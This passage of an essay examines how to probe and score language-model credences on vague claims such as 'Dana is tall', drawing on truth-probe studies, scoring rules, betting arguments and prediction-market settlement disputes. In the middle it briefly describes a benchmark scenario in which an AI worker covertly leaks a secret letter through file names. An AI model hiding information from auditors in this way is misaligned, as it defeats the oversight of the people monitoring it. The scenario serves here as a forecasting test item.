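|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Williams in case C, if 185 cm counts as tall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
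| 0.5 | 0.5 | Every theory in case B; epistemicists and Smith in case C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | The model with a shortfall of 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | Field in case C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Field's credences for a borderline player get the largest penalty in the table. The method also penalises the correct answer in case B, so training pushes the probe away from expressing either ignorance or indeterminacy. The pair 0.35 and 0.35 gets a slightly smaller penalty than 0.5 and 0.5, although the first pair is incoherent for ordinary claims.

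The penalty applies only during training, so a tester could train the probe on ordinary claims and then check whether q and q′ still sum to 1 on borderline ones. The tester has to keep the two numbers separate, because Burns and colleagues average q and 1 − q′, which turns Field's 0 and 0 into 0.5.

Hess and Levine propose extending the method to several probes and to more claims at once, such as "A or B" and "A and B". They suggest that if the numbers remain far from any coherent set, the model may have no belief about the claims, or may have one that the probes missed. For a borderline claim, another possible explanation is that the model treats it as having no settled truth value.

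### A probe with three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject the assumption that credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1. They sort claims by how much support the model's knowledge gives them:

- A claim is true for the model if its support reaches a threshold.
- It is false if the support for its negation reaches a threshold.
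- It is neither if both fall short.

The study's three new datasets contain 22,655 simple statements about which country a city is in, what a medicine treats and what a word means. Roughly 8,200 are true, 8,200 are false and 6,250 are "neither". The "neither" statements use names that a program invented to resemble real ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". About half of the statements in each class contain "not".

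Most earlier probes use only the activations at a statement's last word or punctuation mark. sAwMIL uses the activations at every token (a word or part of a word) and learns which tokens carry the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false until the word "Latvia", so the probe is trained to find the signal there. Three separate classifiers detect "true", "false" and "neither", and a final step turns their scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then lets the probe return more than one label when its prediction is uncertain.

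The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained with only "true" and "false" classes often confidently classified the invented-name statements as one or the other, even after the researchers added a "neither" output for low-confidence cases. Asking the models directly also worked poorly because they tended to overuse one answer. The three-class probe did better and transferred best to topics it hadn't been trained on.

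In the activations, "true" and "false" were also nearly independent rather than exact opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93 for the new probe, where a value close to 1 would mean they lay on a single line and 2 would mean they were fully independent. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a model's support for a claim is always 1 minus its support for the negation.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models encode a third signal, for "neither", distinct from those for "true" and "false". To check whether a probe's direction affects what a model does, they shifted activations along it and measured whether the correct ending of a sentence became more likely than a random one. It did, but they ran this check on the direction for "true", so it doesn't show that the models use the signal for "neither".

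### What the third signal might be

The definition of "neither" covers both kinds of hedge. With a threshold of 0.9, the correct credences in case B (0.5 and 0.5) are both below the threshold, and so are Field's credences in case C (0 and 0). A probe could therefore fit the definition perfectly without distinguishing ignorance from indeterminacy.

Because the names are invented, ignorance is the more natural reading. If "Staakess" does not appear in a model's training data, the model cannot distinguish a made-up name from a real village that the data omitted. The researchers describe these statements as stand-ins for content a model could not have learned, and they call for further checks on whether such statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

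The names could also produce a truth-value gap that doesn't come from vagueness. If nothing is called Staakess, the statement resembles "The king of France is bald", which is neither true nor false on Frege and Strawson's view. A third possibility is that the probe detects unusual strings of letters rather than anything related to truth. Transfer between topics doesn't rule this out, because all three sets use invented words.

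Fictional names help separate these possibilities. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" describes no real city, but the name probably appears many times in models' training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added such statements to the same three sets and tested 21 open models. On average, the models gave higher probability to the words in fictional statements than to those in invented ones, which confirmed that the fictional statements were more familiar.

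To measure how easily each kind of statement disturbs a model's other beliefs, the researchers showed the model 100 fictional or invented statements, then asked about a true statement and counted how often the model stopped calling it true. For statements about cities, the median rates were 51% and 53% with two sets of invented names, 27% with fictional statements, and 17% with fictional statements that are true in their story. For word definitions, the rates were 49% and 67% with invented names, 34% with fictional statements, and 29% with those true in their story.

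In a second version, Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. This changed the probe's classification of fewer than 8% of the true statements it had previously classified as true, and the order of the conditions was less consistent. So familiarity clearly affects how models answer after reading such statements, but the evidence that it affects their activations is much weaker. The study also didn't test whether a probe trained on invented names classifies statements about Bikini Bottom as "neither", which is the most important question here.

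The study offers one hint about borderline claims. The researchers grouped the true statements that models had stopped treating as true. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested a theme for each group, and people reviewed the themes. In 12 of the 21 models, one theme was "borderline semantic relationships", as in "A violin is a string". But rare words were a theme in 15, so these statements were a mixture of unclear and unfamiliar ones.

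In a later study with the same probe, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) are more explicit about the "neither" class, which they interpret as suspended belief. They tested 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters on statements with invented names, but no fictional ones. They describe the invented-name statements as a form of indeterminacy "associated with unfamiliar content", and say that these aren't the only way a model can suspend judgement.

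The main measure is the share of other claims under which the model still holds a belief. For a belief such as "Oslo is in Norway", the probe evaluates "Given x, Oslo is in Norway" for every other claim x in the test set that the model doesn't reject. In the median model, the average share was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. The credence in a claim by itself explained less than half of the variation in this share.

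In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, less stable beliefs changed more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar credences did. But most of the individual differences were too uncertain to rule out chance.

This supports the idea that two equal credences can behave differently when a model receives new information, which is also how cases B and C differ. But the measure gives every other claim equal weight, and most are irrelevant to the belief. In case B, one fact, Dana's height, should change the credence completely. An average over hundreds of unrelated claims would hide that change.

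### Testing the probe on borderline cases

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains the three-class probe on invented names and then applies it, without further training, to borderline claims containing only familiar words. The table shows when the probe should output "neither" under each of three explanations of the signal.

| Test claim | Unfamiliar words | Missing knowledge | No settled truth value |
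|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, 200 cm, is tall | No | No | No |
| Dana, 170 or 200 cm, is tall | No | Yes | No |
| Dana, 185 cm, is tall | No | No | Yes |
| Staakess, 200 cm, is tall | Yes | No | No |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | No | No | Yes, on Frege and Strawson's view |

In the fourth row, the name Staakess is strange, but the claim is clearly true because he is a player in the squad. An epistemicist would also put "yes" under missing knowledge for the 185 cm player. The experiment can't settle whether the epistemicist is right, but it can show whether the model represents a missing height and an unclear boundary in the same way.

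If the probe fails to transfer, the tester should check it on the clear cases before interpreting the failure. The probe was trained on short sentences about cities, medicines and words, while the squad prompts are longer and require comparing heights. If it can't label "tall" true of the 200 cm player and false of the 170 cm player, its output for the 185 cm player is uninformative. The tester should also train a second probe on borderline and clear cases of other vague words, such as "old" and "far apart", and apply it to "tall". If that probe works and the one trained on invented names doesn't, the model has a signal for borderline cases that differs from the third signal in the Trilemma study. If neither works, the model may have no such signal, or a linear probe may be unable to find it.

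Researchers should then run the second probe on the invented-name statements. If it classifies them as "neither" too, the two kinds of hedge probably share a signal, and a probe's "neither" would be as hard to interpret as a stated 50%. These tests require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run them only on open-weight models.

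## Scoring answers when there is no true answer

A model's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each credence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better.

If a claim has a chance p of being true and the model answers q, the expected penalty is

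p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term, so it does best by answering q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. A calibration curve plots how often claims with similar credences turned out true. Both methods need every claim to be marked 0 or 1, but the claim about the 185 cm player can't be marked either way.

### Ten answers and several targets

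In this invented example, two models each give ten credences. Model M gives middling credences to borderline claims, as Smith's theory requires, and model L gives them credences of 0, as Field's theory requires. Forty judges have said whether each player is tall, and they could answer only "yes" or "no".

| Claim | Judges who say "yes" | Degree of truth | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 170 cm player is tall | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
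| The 173 cm player is tall | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The 182 cm player is tall | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The 185 cm player is tall | 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The 188 cm player is tall | 19 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The 194 cm player is tall | 40 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The 197 cm player is tall | 40 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The 200 cm player is tall | 40 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A fair coin will land heads | | | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A counter will be red (3 of 10 are) | | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

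The coin lands tails and the counter is blue. The next table adds up the squared penalties under each way of choosing the targets.

| Target for the borderline players | Target for the coin and counter | M | L | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Outcome | 1.16 | 0.20 | L |
| Majority label, after two judges switch to "yes" at 188 cm | Outcome | 0.96 | 1.20 | M |
| Majority label | Known chance | 0.82 | 0.02 | L |
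| Degree of truth | Known chance | 0.05 | 0.79 | M |
| Share of judges | Known chance | 0.13 | 0.41 | M |
| "Not clearly true" counts as false | Known chance | 0.82 | 0.02 | L |
| None (items left out) | Known chance | 0.05 | 0.02 | L |

Majority labels are the worst choice. If two of the 40 judges change their minds about one player, the ranking can reverse even though neither model's answers have changed. Majority labels also reward a model that draws a sharp line just above 188 cm and treats no player as borderline. L does well only because the test leaves out the claim "not tall". L would give that claim 0 as well, while the majority label would be 1. With both claims included, L would lose 3 points on the three borderline players and M would lose 1.54.

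Counting "not clearly true" as false avoids that problem, because "tall" and "not tall" both get a target of 0. But this assumes that Field is right. It also doesn't work for the coin, because it would penalise the sensible answer of 0.5.

Using degrees of truth as targets assumes that Smith is right, and someone still has to explain where the 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 come from. Williams (2011), reviewing Smith's book in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, argues that even a known degree of truth doesn't fix the right attitude. A perfectly informed believer might have a credence of 0.5 in a half-true claim, or might be disposed to judge it true half the time and false the other half. Asking the model for a number would test for the first attitude, and sampling its answer repeatedly would test for the second. Combined claims are also difficult to score, because Smith's logic classes "tall or not tall" as a logical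 truth, which suggests a target of 1, but its degree of truth at 185 cm is 0.5.

Leaving out borderline items is fair on every theory and is the best choice for a general accuracy score. But it can't show how a model handles borderline cases, and a tester could drop inconvenient items by calling them borderline. Testers should therefore finalize the list of exclusions before the models answer.

### Human answer shares

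The share of judges who say "yes" has the advantage of being measurable. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued for using it instead of the majority label. Suppose 70% of judges call each of ten players tall, and a model gives a 70% probability that each player is tall. The majority label is always "tall", so the model is scored as right all ten times, and the gap between its 100% accuracy and 70% confidence counts as a calibration error of 0.30. To remove the error, the model would have to claim certainty about players on whom the judges disagree.

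They showed this on sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. An "oracle" that reported the share of people who gave each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, had an error of 0.14. A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched them almost exactly on fewer items than before.

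Baan and colleagues propose scoring that distance. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the gap between the model's credence and the share of people who say "yes". On the three borderline players, the gap averages 0.16 for M and 0.34 for L. The measure needs many judges per item. If 70% of people would say "yes" but the tester asks only one person, an answer of 1 has an expected gap of 0.30, while the honest answer of 0.7 has an expected gap of 0.42. Squaring the gap removes this incentive to exaggerate.

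More recent methods use repeated labels to recover information lost in an average share. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) reviews several of them, including one by Johnson and colleagues that predicts pairs of answers to the same question. Pairs help tell case B from case C. Suppose a model answers 50% to both, and the tester tells two judges Dana's actual height. The judges will always agree in case B, but only about 55% of the time in case C, where 35% of judges say "yes" (0.35² + 0.65²). A tester can ask the model how likely two informed judges are to agree, and score its answer against what the judges did.

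The share of judges who would call Dana tall describes the judges and not Dana, so Field's believer has no reason to match their credence in "Dana is tall" to it. Asking "What share of judges would call Dana tall?" avoids this problem because the question has a true answer on every theory. A model can answer 35% while giving "Dana is tall" a credence of 0.

### Known chances and ProbabilityBench

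In the ten-item example, M's answers about the coin and the counter score a perfect 0 against the known chances, and L's score 0.02. L's answers score better than M's against the outcomes (0.20 versus 0.34) only because neither event happened.

ProbabilityBench, published in October 2026, removes this kind of luck from more realistic tasks. Dai and colleagues wrote simulations of peer review, company defaults and audits of an AI system that may be leaking a secret. They turn each simulated case into a short memo that leaves out some relevant facts. Because they know how often every hidden state occurs, they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo.

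In the leak audits, an AI worker hides a secret letter at a fixed place in a file name half of the time, and otherwise fills that place at random. One memo reveals that the secret is among the eight letters from a to h, and the letter in the relevant place is h. That letter had a chance of 1/8 if the worker hid the secret and 1/26 if not, so the probability of a leak is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 0.765

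The models have to infer the rule from other memos with known outcomes. With 25 such examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two settings. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

Exact probabilities also show a weakness of calibration curves. A model that gave every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would be perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions wouldn't distinguish good papers from bad ones.

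This solves the problem of scoring ignorance and chance, but not indeterminacy. Hidden facts settle every simulated outcome as 0 or 1, so each memo resembles case B rather than case C, which has no hidden outcome to predict. Some memos contain vague phrases, such as "of narrow interest", but each phrase stands for one exact level in the simulation.

### What a bet on a borderline claim pays

*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) sets out how the accuracy and betting arguments for coherence change without bivalence. When a bet pays £1 if Dana is tall and nothing if Dana is not, the bookmaker also needs a rule for what to pay if Dana is borderline.

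| Payment if Dana is borderline | Credences in "tall" and "not tall" in case C that avoid a sure loss | View they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | Field |
| 50p | 0.5 and 0.5 | Smith |
| £1 | 1 and 1 | Borderline players are both tall and not tall |
| The stake back | Any | None in particular |

The bookmaker's payout rule determines which believer is certain to lose money. If the bookmaker pays nothing on either bet, Smith's believer buys both for 50p each and loses £1. If the bookmaker pays 50p on each bet, Field's believer sells both for nothing and loses £1.

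The mathematician Jeff Paris proved the general result in 2001. As Williams presents it, credences avoid a sure loss exactly when they are weighted averages of the possible payouts:

credence in p = c₁ × (payout on p in possibility 1) + … + cₙ × (payout on p in possibility n)

The weights c₁ to cₙ are the believer's credences in the possibilities, and they sum to 1. If every payout is 0 or 1 and exactly one of "tall" and "not tall" wins, this is ordinary probability. With other payouts, it still rules out some sets of credences, even without bivalence. In case B, where Dana can't be borderline, the credences in "tall" and "not tall" must still sum to 1 under every rule.

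This formula doesn't cover the rule that returns the stake. Under that rule, the believer in case D wins if Dana is 200 cm tall and gets the stake back if Dana is 185 cm, so the fair price is the full £1. This price is useful because, like the second question in the two-question format, it measures how likely Dana is to be tall supposing that Dana isn't borderline. It doesn't measure the credence that Dana is tall, which is 0.5 for Field and 0.75 for Smith.

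The accuracy argument has the same structure, but it replaces the bookmaker's payout with the credence that a perfectly informed believer would have. Williams points out that the two numbers should match. If the informed credence in a half-true claim is 0.5 but a bet on it pays nothing, then a credence of 0.5 in "tall and not tall" is perfectly accurate and also guarantees a loss. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends another accuracy argument to non-classical logics, but only where the informed credence is always 0 or 1, so it covers Field's value of 0 but not Smith's value of 0.5.

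A tester can therefore use these arguments to check a model against a theory already chosen, but not to choose the theory. The rule that pays 50p also faces a practical objection. Keefe calls bets with partial winnings unworkable, because nobody could settle how much to pay.

### How prediction markets settle vague words

Prediction markets have to settle bets on vague claims with real money. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a claim settles as "yes" and nothing if it settles as "no", so a price of 26 cents is roughly a credence of 0.26. When the claim contains a vague word, that credence depends on both what traders expect to happen and how they expect the settler to read the word.

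Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician will wear an obvious suit and a 20% chance of a borderline outfit, which the settler would count as a suit 40% of the time. The contract is worth 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 18 cents. Once the politician appears in the borderline outfit, it is worth 40 cents, and the price now depends only on how the settler is expected to decide.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when traders on Polymarket bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket that some people called a suit. Disputes on Polymarket go to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, 93% of the votes in the last round were for "no suit", and the market settled as "no" on 8 July. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up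 After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market had initially gone to "yes", and that more than 57% of the $242 million in trading, about $138 million, came in the final six days, after the deadline. Everyone could already see the outfit by then, so the price reflected how traders expected token holders to vote.

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Polymarket had to decide whether this was an invasion. Quartz reports that Polymarket ruled it was not, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The price of an invasion by 31 January then fell below 5%, according to Newser's *Betting Market*, although nothing about the raid had changed. The price had largely measured how Polymarket would read "invasion", but after the ruling it measured the chance of an event, a further operation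 that met the stated definition. The market settled as "No", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

The June 2026 dispute was over whether an interim agreement announced by the United States and Iran counted as the "permanent" peace deal that Polymarket's traders had bet on. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. More than 99% of the votes were for "yes" while voting was still open, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, and a price listing by Struct (2026) showed the contract at 100%. Under the rules, voters decided only whether the agreement signalled a lasting end to hostilities, so the price was not a forecast that the peace would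 last.

Kalshi, a rival exchange, came closest to treating a borderline claim as borderline when it paid out. Traders had bet on who would "perform" at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. The rapper Cardi B danced in the show, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi cited the ambiguity and paid 26 cents to "yes" holders and 74 cents to "no" holders, while Polymarket settled its own contract as "yes". One Kalshi user complained to the federal regulator, according to CBS News.

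The 26 cents shows that partial payouts are workable. Kalshi took the figure from the last trade before it paused the market, so it reflected what traders expected Kalshi to decide rather than a degree of truth. Keefe is still right that nobody measured how far Cardi B had performed. A forecaster who had said 70% would get a Brier penalty of 0.09 from Polymarket's settlement and 0.19 from Kalshi's.

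Testers who take questions from prediction markets face the same problem, because a model can predict an event correctly and still lose points for misjudging a vote on how the market should settle. Testers can leave out questions that ended in a dispute over wording. They can also ask the model separately what will happen and how the named exchange will settle the contract, and score only the second answer against the settlement.
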